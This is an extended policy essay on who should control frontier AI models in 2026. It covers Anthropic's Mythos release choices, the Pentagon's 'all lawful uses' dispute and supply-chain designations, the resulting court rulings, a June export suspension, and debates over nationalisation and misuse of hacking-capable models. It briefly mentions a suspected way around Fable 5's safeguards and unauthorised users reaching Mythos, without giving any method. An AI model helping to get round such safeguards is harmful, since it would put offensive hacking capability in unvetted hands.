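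### The case for leaving companies in charge

The developer is the first to know what its model can do. Anthropic had the tests, the engineers and the means to switch off an account. Some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it on 7 April. The executive order that set up a voluntary federal review did not appear until 2 June. An agency that wanted to choose the users in April would have had to ask Anthropic what the model could do and build an access system from scratch.

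Competition is a second argument for private control. Anthropic and OpenAI tried different ways of selecting users within a week of each other, and each could copy what worked. A single government programme would probably have picked one design and kept it. Having two suppliers also had a practical benefit, because OpenAI's model found 81 flaws in Firefox after Anthropic's had already been used on it for months.

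Writing for the R Street Institute, Thierer makes a broader version of this case. He describes markets as a process of discovery in which firms try ideas and customers show which ones work. Under state ownership, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He thinks minority stakes and profit-sharing lead to the same problem because they rest on the same belief that AI is too important to leave to competition.

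This is a good argument against a state-owned monopoly, especially since the lead passed between companies during 2026. It is less convincing on who should choose the users. Markets correct a bad product because disappointed customers leave. If Anthropic gave Mythos to a partner with poor security, and a thief used that access to shut down a hospital, the hospital could not leave, because it was never Anthropic's customer. Thierer prefers generally applicable rules, so he could accept a law that makes the company pay for such harm and still oppose public ownership.

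### Objections to company control

A company can change its own promises, as Anthropic did when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, the day its staff began using Mythos Preview. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an online summary, the new version relies less on fixed danger thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, with regular public reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The public reports give outsiders more information, but it is harder to hold a company to overall judgements than to fixed thresholds.

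Even the commitments that remain are hard to enforce. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, a forum post, argues that the company missed its own deadline. Anthropic treated 7 April as the release date and published its discussion that day, although partners already had the model. No regulator was in a position to rule on whether the post's reading of the policy is right.

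Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access. In April it was considering offers that valued it at more than $900 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier calling the launch "very much a PR play", though he also thought people were right to panic about its implications. If the White House was right about the shortage of computing power, Anthropic could not have served everyone anyway, and a short list of large customers would have suited it for reasons unrelated to safety. But the company paused its general releases of advanced models in November, eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had strong reason to please investors. Its motives are probably mixed, and outsiders cannot tell from a single decision which mattered most.

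People left off the list have a different complaint. In *The Mythos Paradox*, benvanroo, who runs a defence AI company, objects that a private company set the order of access to a strategic capability and put banks and technology firms ahead of US national security agencies. benvanroo adds that a foreign spy service could find it easier to break into one of the 50 partners than into Anthropic. The objection about the order of access has weakened since April, because The Next Web later reported that the National Security Agency had been given access. The concern about break-ins became stronger when the list grew to 200.

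Other governments and foreign companies had less influence. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Some European banks got no access, and the French developer Mistral AI began building its own model in response. Anthropic had 200 partners, but it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply separately. In October the company launched OSS Scanner, which checks qualifying projects for free if they sign up. This helps small projects find flaws, but nobody reviews the reports before they reach the maintainers, who then have more reports to sort through.

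The Stimson Center's warning about concentrated power applies to both gated releases by companies and export controls by governments, because whoever restricts a model decides who may use it and what answers they get. Anthropic's hidden distillation filter is a small example of this control. Foreign users who cannot rely on American models may turn to Chinese ones. Stimson also puts repairs first because it expects comparable models to be widely available soon anyway. It points out that while Washington was tightening access, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks.

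The repair figures support Stimson's claim that patching is the neglected part of the problem. They do not show that restricting access caused the neglect, because a government can limit who uses a model and still pay people to fix software. Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

Wider access would not clear the backlog by itself either. If thousands more people used a Mythos-class model to search open-source code, the same volunteers would get even more reports. Wider access helps most when it goes to people who can fix what they find. The small software suppliers and volunteer maintainers who tend to miss out under Anthropic's 100-million-person yardstick are among those with the best claim to be given access next.

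## How a government can direct a company it does not own

The US government's powers over a private AI company work better for stopping it than for making it do something. The government owned no part of Anthropic in June 2026, yet a letter from the Commerce Department led the company to withdraw its two newest models for two weeks. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had shut Claude out of military contracts. The Pentagon had originally wanted a contract without Anthropic's limits on how the military could use Claude, and in late November it still did not have one.

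### The instruments

Any agency can set conditions on what it buys. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence secretary Pete Hegseth, whom the Trump administration calls the Secretary of War, told his department on 9 January to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Under such a term, a supplier cannot forbid any use that the law allows. Officials can add the term to a draft contract in a day, but it binds only companies that sign, and a large company may be able to refuse. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, which a company of its size could afford to lose. If a supplier criticises an agency in public, the Constitution allows the agency to buy from someone else but not to punish the supplier for the criticism.

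The Defense Production Act (DPA) goes further because a company cannot simply decline a priority order for national defence. The president can delegate the power to a department, and officials don't need a court's permission, so an order can take effect within weeks. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act's information powers to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review.

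It is doubtful whether the Defense Production Act lets the government force a company to sell its product on new terms. The Commerce Department's rules for priority orders under the Act let a supplier reject a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, and no court has decided whether an AI company's usage policy counts as one of those terms. A priority order also does not transfer ownership of the company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and a president who seized an AI company without that authority would face the same objection.

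A supply-chain designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose product it considers unsafe to depend on. Two laws allow this. Congress passed the older one, section 3252 of the military code, in 2010 because it feared attacks through foreign-made technology. It lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. The secretary must first consult officials, state in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The danger must come from an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert the system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader and covers manipulation by "any person". Designations under either law can take effect immediately. The government cannot use them to order a company to do anything, so they change a company's behaviour only if it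 fears losing the business.

Under export controls, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad, or releases them to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. These decisions are hard to challenge in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order breaches the Constitution or goes beyond the Act. Export controls less clearly cover a model that people use remotely on a server, because the department has traditionally treated remote use of software as a service, not an export.

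The least coercive method is to bring a company's staff into an agency. Gizmodo's *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency (NSA), where their work included at least adapting its models to particular uses. An agency cannot conscript engineers, so this depends on the company's consent. It can also take a long time to arrange. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. Once the engineers are there, officials can ask for changes to a model without issuing an order.

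### The fight over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed them to use it for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking. Offensive hacking is the military use that matters most for a Mythos-class model, and Anthropic had agreed to it months before announcing such a model. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

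In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, replied that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it.

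Hegseth had a point, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but not Amodei. But a promise to stay within the law protects people only as far as the law does, and Amodei had complained that surveillance law had fallen behind.

The two sides also disagreed about how much say Anthropic was asking for. At a meeting in December 2025, the company offered to allow exceptions to its limits if officials called to ask. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, took this as a demand for a role in approving military operations. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The company could not have policed its limits anyway, because they existed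 only in the contract and it could not see what the military did with the model.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company endangers the military and the second that the military cannot do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

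The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, a week after the first threat. The Treasury and other departments stopped using Claude within days, and more than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Michael still kept negotiating, and on 4 March he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close". The Pentagon did not carry out the threat to use the DPA.

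OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, its contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If those clauses bind the Pentagon as firmly as OpenAI implies, the Pentagon agreed to much of what it had refused to accept from Anthropic. Amodei did not believe the clauses were that binding, and called the protections "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

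### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the 2018 law. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation under the 2010 law and to the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. She blocked them on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August.

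Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government did not rebut this. Lin also found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers, because the 2010 law does not let him forbid contractors from dealing with a company on matters unrelated to national security systems.

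The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

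Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains why the court ruled against Anthropic. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and could train the next version to refuse more. Anthropic could not access the versions it had already delivered, but this did not help its case because the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. On free speech, Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

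Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that Congress used "manipulate" to mean deliberate deception, because the word appears in the law beside others such as "sabotage". A contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract is not deceiving anyone. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are legally compatible because the definitions differ, and Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They disagree more about the danger itself. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, which is a good safeguard against hidden changes. Testing does not help if the new version openly refuses a task and the only alternative is an outdated model. That is a real problem for a military customer, but it is also an ordinary reason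 to change supplier, which the Pentagon could have done without calling Anthropic a security risk.

Katsas's reading could also apply well beyond Claude. Every frontier lab trains its models to refuse some requests, including requests for help with hacking. If that training counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude almost any lab whose limits it dislikes, provided it can explain why those limits endanger national security. This would put far more pressure on a lab that depends on military sales than on one that earns its money elsewhere.

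The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. It keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had taken a law about hostile foreign actors and applied it to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case,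 citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the government.

### The NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA is part of the department that blacklisted Anthropic. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos by mid-April, about six weeks after the designation. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let other agencies use it too. Gizmodo later reported that the NSA's offensive use of the model was probably aimed at Iran as well as China. It was unclear whether Anthropic's engineers at the agency were helping with the operations themselves. These are press accounts of secret work, so the details may be wrong. But Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate on Mythos with a company it considered an intolerable security risk.

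Michael has given an explanation outside court, in two CNBC interviews recounted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In May he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, because it was particularly good at finding and patching flaws. In November he said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for war activities or for tasks Anthropic prohibits. His statement does not rule out other uses by the NSA.

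Michael's distinction does not fit well with the argument that won in the D.C. Circuit, although an agency can reasonably trust a tool for one job and not for another. If the danger is that Anthropic will train the next version to refuse more, that danger applies to a hacking model too. More likely, the NSA wanted the best tool available, and in April no other company had announced a model equal to Mythos for building exploits. According to the same CNBC reporting, the military had made a similar choice before, when it used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the contract talks had collapsed.

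This case is awkward for supporters of nationalisation. If the reports are right, the NSA got the model, engineers to adapt it and a free choice of targets without owning the company or compelling it to do anything.

### The June suspension

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June barred non-US nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers, presumably because it could not quickly establish every user's nationality, including that of foreign employees at American firms. It restored some access on 26 June, and the government lifted the restriction on 30 June.

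The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had alerted officials to the suspected way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government gave no evidence or specifics, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was too limited to justify a broad restriction. The Cairo Review also raises the possibility of classified information that Chinese actors had gained some access to Mythos, but says this was probably not the main reason. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the government overreacted.

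Even if the danger was serious, nationality was a poor guide to which users were dangerous. A way round the safeguards works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a Canadian engineer repairing a hospital's software threatens no one. The letter also covered Mythos 5, so the suspension took a tool away from vetted defenders who were fixing flaws.

The government probably used a rule about foreigners because it had rejected licensing ten days earlier, which left it with no better power. The Cairo Review describes officials, intelligence agencies and cloud companies improvising the decision together, and argues that the lack of a settled procedure will lead to demands for more formal powers. It also suggests that cloud companies may become a kind of regulator. Amazon would have a conflict of interest in that role, because it has invested in Anthropic and sells its own AI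 models.

The government's best defence is that officials could not have waited for a long hearing if a method for turning a public model into a hacking tool had begun to spread. But they could have suspended the model first and shown their evidence to a judge or an independent tester within a few days. Instead, the restriction ended after 18 days without any public ruling on whether it had been justified.

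### Has soft nationalisation begun?

The Cairo Review expects American control to grow in stages. The government first uses reporting and testing to see what companies are doing. It then requires permission for some activities, such as releasing weights or giving users access to dangerous capabilities. Classified work and state direction of computing power come only after that. In this account, the first stage is already happening and the June dispute was an early test of the second.

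Tech Policy Press defines nationalisation more broadly, as beginning with equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government contracts, export controls and security vetoes. By that definition nationalisation has certainly begun, but it has also begun at almost every large defence supplier. Asking which of the five rights have moved to the state is a more demanding test.

| Right | What the state held in 2026 | For how long | Outside review |
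|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nothing in Anthropic as of June | – | – |
| Custody of the weights | Copies of Claude on government or contractor systems that Anthropic cannot reach | Since before 2026 | None needed; Anthropic agreed by contract |
| Release authority | The power to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | No public ruling |
| Selection of users | The exclusion of non-US nationals, and informal influence over who got Mythos Preview | 18 days for the exclusion; since April for the influence | No public ruling |
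| Authority over offensive use | The NSA's reported choice of targets | Since spring 2026 | Secret intelligence oversight, if any |

Most of this is weaker than the word "nationalisation" suggests. The government did not take ownership of Anthropic. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, and the government already holds 10 percent of Intel, the chipmaker, but neither gives it any right over Anthropic. The government obtained the copies of Claude on military systems by agreement, and Anthropic kept its own weights. The NSA did not take the power to attack foreign networks from Anthropic, which had no legal right to attack them. Anthropic's policy already allowed the military to use Claude for hacking.

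Release authority is different because Anthropic lost it against its will. Taking it was the government's most intrusive action of the year and received the least scrutiny. The supply-chain designations affected Anthropic's sales to the government and its contractors. Two courts examined them, and outside parties filed 15 briefs in the D.C. Circuit alone. The June letter led to the worldwide withdrawal of two products but produced no comparable public record. It relied on the quickest of the government's powers, which was also the one Congress had placed furthest from ordinary judicial review.

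Control over access also moved back to Anthropic, six months after the government had told it which users to exclude. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that on 1 December Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for US government work. The teams first have to pass Anthropic's own vetting programme.

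The best evidence for the thesis is informal influence, which is less visible than an order. The Cairo Review cites reports that AI executives now believe officials expect early access to new models and continuous consultation about major launches, even though the June order made early access voluntary. A company that has had to withdraw two products has good reason to consult officials before it releases a third. This influence may last longer than any order, and a court cannot review it because there is no order to challenge.

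Soft nationalisation has happened in episodes. The events of 2026 do not yet support The Cairo Review's description of a durable regime in which the labs operate like regulated strategic infrastructure, since the government lifted its one restriction on releases and failed to get the contract it wanted. Military dependence is the closest to happening of the developments that The Cairo Review says could change this. If the NSA comes to rely on a Mythos-class model for its operations, it will want a guarantee that the supplier cannot withdraw the model or train the next version to refuse. Anthropic has already shown the Pentagon that it may not give such a guarantee voluntarily.

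## Who may hold the power to attack: companies, states and abuse

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Others, such as security guards, may sometimes use force, but the state decides when. In March 2026, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over contract terms, several commentators applied this idea to AI. Their argument runs as follows.

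1. Only the state may decide who uses force.
2. A model that can disable power grids or hospitals is a means of force.
3. Whoever holds such a model commands that force.
4. Therefore no private company should hold one.

The economist Noah Smith gives a version of this in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion), and the technology analyst Ben Thompson gives a harsher one in *Anthropic and Alignment* (Stratechery).

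### Testing the argument from force

Smith explains the state's monopoly through American weapons law. A citizen may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. One nuclear bomb would not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop the bomb's owner from destroying a city. States therefore have good reason to control any weapon that would let a private owner defy them.

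Thompson's version does not depend on whether the state is in the right. He argues that the United States will not tolerate an "independent power structure", and that the government will destroy Anthropic or remove Amodei if the company refuses to submit. He may be right about what the government will do, but this is a poor justification for doing it, since few people would call a dictatorship's intolerance of an independent newspaper a reason to close the newspaper.

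A state's monopoly on force also stops at its border. Mythos can attack a German network as easily as an American one, and Germany claims the same monopoly on its own territory. If the US government took over the model, the power to attack German networks would pass from a foreign company to a foreign state.

Whether hacking counts as force depends on what the hacker does. Opening the circuit breakers at a power station can black out a city, just as bombing the station can. Reading an official's email is spying, while fixing a software flaw is neither force nor spying. The same AI model can do all of this and also write payroll software. Smith accepts that societies leave some deadly machines, such as cars, in private hands because they are so useful. States regulate cars by licensing drivers and registering vehicles, without taking ownership of them all.

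Both writers rely on a comparison with nuclear weapons, which Amodei had invited in January by likening the sale of advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson concedes that current models do not rival the US military, and Smith writes mostly about what he expects soon. Both wrote before the Mythos announcement, but the tests since then do not show that models have reached that level, because the owner of a Mythos-class model still lacks most of what an intelligence agency has.

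Holding a model with state-level hacking capability puts an AI company very close to being able to attack, but gives it no right to do so. Anthropic's staff could order Mythos to attack a bank today, and probably nobody outside the company could physically stop them in time. Criminal law and the company's own controls restrain them. A chemical company is in a similar position with its poisons, although it would need lorries and many willing workers to attack with them.

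In practice, too, someone can command a model without owning it. The Pentagon does not own Claude but has used copies of it that Anthropic cannot reach. The unauthorised users who got into Mythos in April could give it instructions without owning or guarding it.

The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that no company may decide to attack and that the state must be able to enforce that ban. For this, the state needs authority over how the capability is used, but it doesn't need to own the company. Private firms build American missiles and warplanes without breaking the state's monopoly, because they do not choose the targets. Neither Thompson nor Smith asks for public ownership. Thompson wants new laws and stronger oversight, and Smith wants governments to consider regulating AI as they regulate weapons.

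A company that attacks nobody but refuses to supply the state is a harder case. Thompson treats Anthropic's refusals over surveillance and autonomous weapons as a claim to power over the military. But a company does not gain a military force of its own by refusing to supply the military, which can turn to another supplier.

The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Noahpinion, agrees that private firms should probably not set policy for the military. But he thinks the Pentagon should have just cancelled the contract and said why, and that its threat to ruin the company was an attack on private property itself. Cancelling works as long as the Pentagon has other suppliers. If only one company had a model that could get into an enemy's air defences, its refusal would limit what the country could do in a war, and the case for compelling it would be much stronger. No company held a lead like that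 for more than about five months in 2026.

### Executives whom nobody elected

Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms company Anduril, asked in a post that Stratechery quotes whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* applies the same concern to model releases. People were relieved in April that Anthropic had held Mythos back, but they were relying on the company's goodwill. The next developer might get the same test results and still sell its model widely or publish the weights.

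The essay also points out that a government still needs the leading labs' products even if it declines to regulate them, so Washington depended on a company it was in open conflict with. The essay's claim that no government could have stopped a release looks weaker since the Commerce Department's letter in June, although officials had to improvise that power.

Shareholders do little to fill this gap. Cohen (2025), a legal scholar, argues that a small group of very wealthy men shape the biggest technology platforms according to their personal beliefs. She attributes their power partly to inventive uses of corporate governance law. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares, but a small investor gets very little say over who runs the company and none over who may use Mythos.

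An unelected official, such as the director of the NSA, can be accountable, but only if someone who answers to the public can find out what the official is doing and overrule it. In April, officials knew about Mythos but had no settled procedure for overruling Anthropic. A proposal in Just Security would give a regulator the power to test models and pause their release. This would provide both knowledge and control, and shareholders would still own the company.

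Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on the news site Zeteo on 30 October, that the public should take over the companies. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. As evidence, he cites a bill drafted by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing about $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as asking for permission to kill up to 50 people.

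That reading is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product in advance does not make smaller harms legal. California already uses a similar threshold, according to Just Security, but only requires companies to report what they are doing about the risk. By Ackerman's own description, Anthropic's bill would go further.

Ackerman is more convincing about how little the public knows. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. People outside the labs cannot tell whether such forecasts are honest warnings or a way to attract investors. In a follow-up, Ackerman calls control of AI "a sovereignty question" and says the people must win it.

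But public ownership would not necessarily let the public see more, because a department that classified its AI work could hide it better than a company can. Taking over Anthropic by Ackerman's method could also weaken the court best placed to restrain the government's use of the model. In *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, a late-2025 essay in Forever Wars, he described the state as the only power that could match the oligarchs. He proposed using the president's emergency economic powers against them, and noted that judges had been reluctant to intervene in national-security cases. If the Supreme Court stood in the way, he was prepared to have the government add judges to it, or threaten to.

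Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has expressed some sympathy for a public AI project. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports that he took questions on X the weekend after OpenAI signed with the Pentagon. Futurism quotes him as saying that it had long seemed to him that it "might be better" if the government built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman added that he did not know whether nationalisation would happen and that it did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal* reports that he then spoke in favour of a close partnership with governments.

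### A government with its own model

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, has warned of "Central Government AI". He posted his objections on X on 5 June, while Trump was hinting that he liked the idea of public stakes (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has warned about social credit, in which a government scores people's behaviour and rewards or punishes them accordingly.

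Both fear what a government could do with a powerful model on top of the powers it already has. If Anthropic used Mythos to read a critic's messages, it would be committing a crime, and the police could arrest its executives. A government that did the same could classify the operation and arrest the critic, and the federal officials who ought to investigate would work for the same president as the people who carried it out.

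State ownership of the model would remove some of the remaining obstacles to abuse. An agency that wants a model to refuse less now has to ask a supplier, so people outside the government learn of the request. A state laboratory could train the refusals away on an official's order. Mass surveillance has also required many people, some of whom might object. Amodei noted in a February statement, reprinted by Stratechery, that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Thompson, who sides with the government on who should decide, agrees that many apparent safeguards were only the difficulty of carrying out surveillance. A hacking model could also break into phones and accounts to collect data that isn't for sale.

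A government might abuse even a small stake in a company. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick describes such stakes as a cut that Trump demands in return for not attacking the companies. He also complains that investors who had denounced the Biden administration's mild AI guidelines did not object to these demands. If he is right, a president's allies may not restrain him even when he does what they used to condemn.

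Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) similarly criticises both parties for wanting the federal government to have shares, board seats and vetoes, which the right justifies by national security and the left by democracy. Senator Sanders's plan would give the government voting shares and the power to block company decisions. Any later president would inherit those powers, including one Sanders would not trust with them.

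Some socialists reject nationalisation for a different reason. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is designed to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that a new owner would not change that. The essay is mostly about work, but a version of its argument applies to hacking, because a list of unpatched flaws is as useful for spying to a ministry as to a company.

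The choice between company and state control may also be too simple. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, describe how public authority and private technology fuse. They use the example of Palantir, which sells software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. Governments remain formally in charge but increasingly see and classify people through systems that companies build. The NSA's reported use of Mythos, with Anthropic's engineers in the agency, fits this description. Outsiders may then face both official and commercial secrecy.

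### What can restrain each of them

*How scary is Claude Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses discomfort with any company or government having unrestricted access to the model, even one the writer likes. Companies and governments can be restricted in quite different ways.

| Check | On a company | On a government | If the attack is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can punish the company or award damages | Can block an order, but often defer on national security | Weak: a victim must know enough to sue |
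| Elections | No direct effect | Can remove the leaders | Weak until someone reveals the attack |
| Legislators | Can demand documents and pass laws | Can also cut budgets and question officials in private | Partial: a few members may know but be unable to speak |
| Rivals | Can offer an alternative | None at home | Weak |
| Staff | Can refuse, resign and often speak out | Can refuse or resign, but risk prosecution for revealing secrets | Fairly strong: some of them must know |
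| Customers | Can leave | Taxpayers cannot leave | Weak |

Secrecy does the most damage to the checks people usually mean when they call a government accountable. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign-intelligence surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. Four months later newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. A secret court had been approving the collection for years, and some members of Congress knew about it but could not tell the public. The public checks worked only after Snowden had risked prison to reveal the programme. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law used to justify the bulk collection had never authorised it, and Congress ended the practice.

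Private suppliers can be a check on secret state action too, because an agency has to tell them something about what it wants. Stratechery, although it criticises Anthropic, says one might have hoped that telephone companies would take a stand like Anthropic's in the Snowden era. This check works best before the supplier signs the contract, because afterwards the supplier may be unable to see how the agency uses the model, as happened to Anthropic with Claude.

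Employees of a private company can usually speak more freely than intelligence officers. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September and publicly attacked how the labs were developing AI. Sharma and Monalisa add that some current Anthropic researchers echoed parts of his warning. An NSA employee who revealed details of a classified model could go to prison. But a company keeps its model when employees resign, and those who leave may be the ones most likely to have refused a later order. If models take over more of the work, an attack will need fewer willing employees, whether a company or a government orders it.

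Customers have less influence over a hacking model than over an ordinary product. Newport mentions in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People* that Marcus has called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Anthropic has concentrated on selling to businesses, so a consumer boycott would probably hurt it less than it would hurt OpenAI. The state can turn customers against a company that resists it, as when the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in March gave some of its business customers doubts.

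Investors did little to check Anthropic either. On 18 November Marcus joined the law professors Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig and many others in signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power". Before the company's share offering, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the group was joining them. Investors still made the offering the largest on record. Marcus has thus warned against concentrating power in either the state or Anthropic, which is consistent if he is worried about power that nobody can check.

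### Whether competition limits abuse

A government that wants to misuse a model needs only one willing supplier. Suppose four companies each have an 80 percent chance of refusing an abusive order and decide independently. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so the government will probably find a supplier. With only one company, the chance of refusal would be 80 percent.

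Events in early 2026 partly fit this picture, since OpenAI quickly took Anthropic's place at the Pentagon. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that Elon Musk, who controls the AI company xAI, promised "patriotic" support. He soon had a deal for the military to use xAI's Grok model on classified systems, despite officials' concerns about the model's security.

But Anthropic's refusal seems to have pushed OpenAI towards stricter terms. OpenAI's deal met a backlash, and Altman admitted that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) reports that he was working with the Pentagon on additions to the contract meant to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans and stop intelligence agencies such as the NSA from relying on OpenAI's services. In Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic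 rift* (2026), he also promises not to take part in mass surveillance even if it becomes legal. If OpenAI had been the only supplier, it would probably have faced less pressure to change the contract, because there would have been no rival to compare it with.

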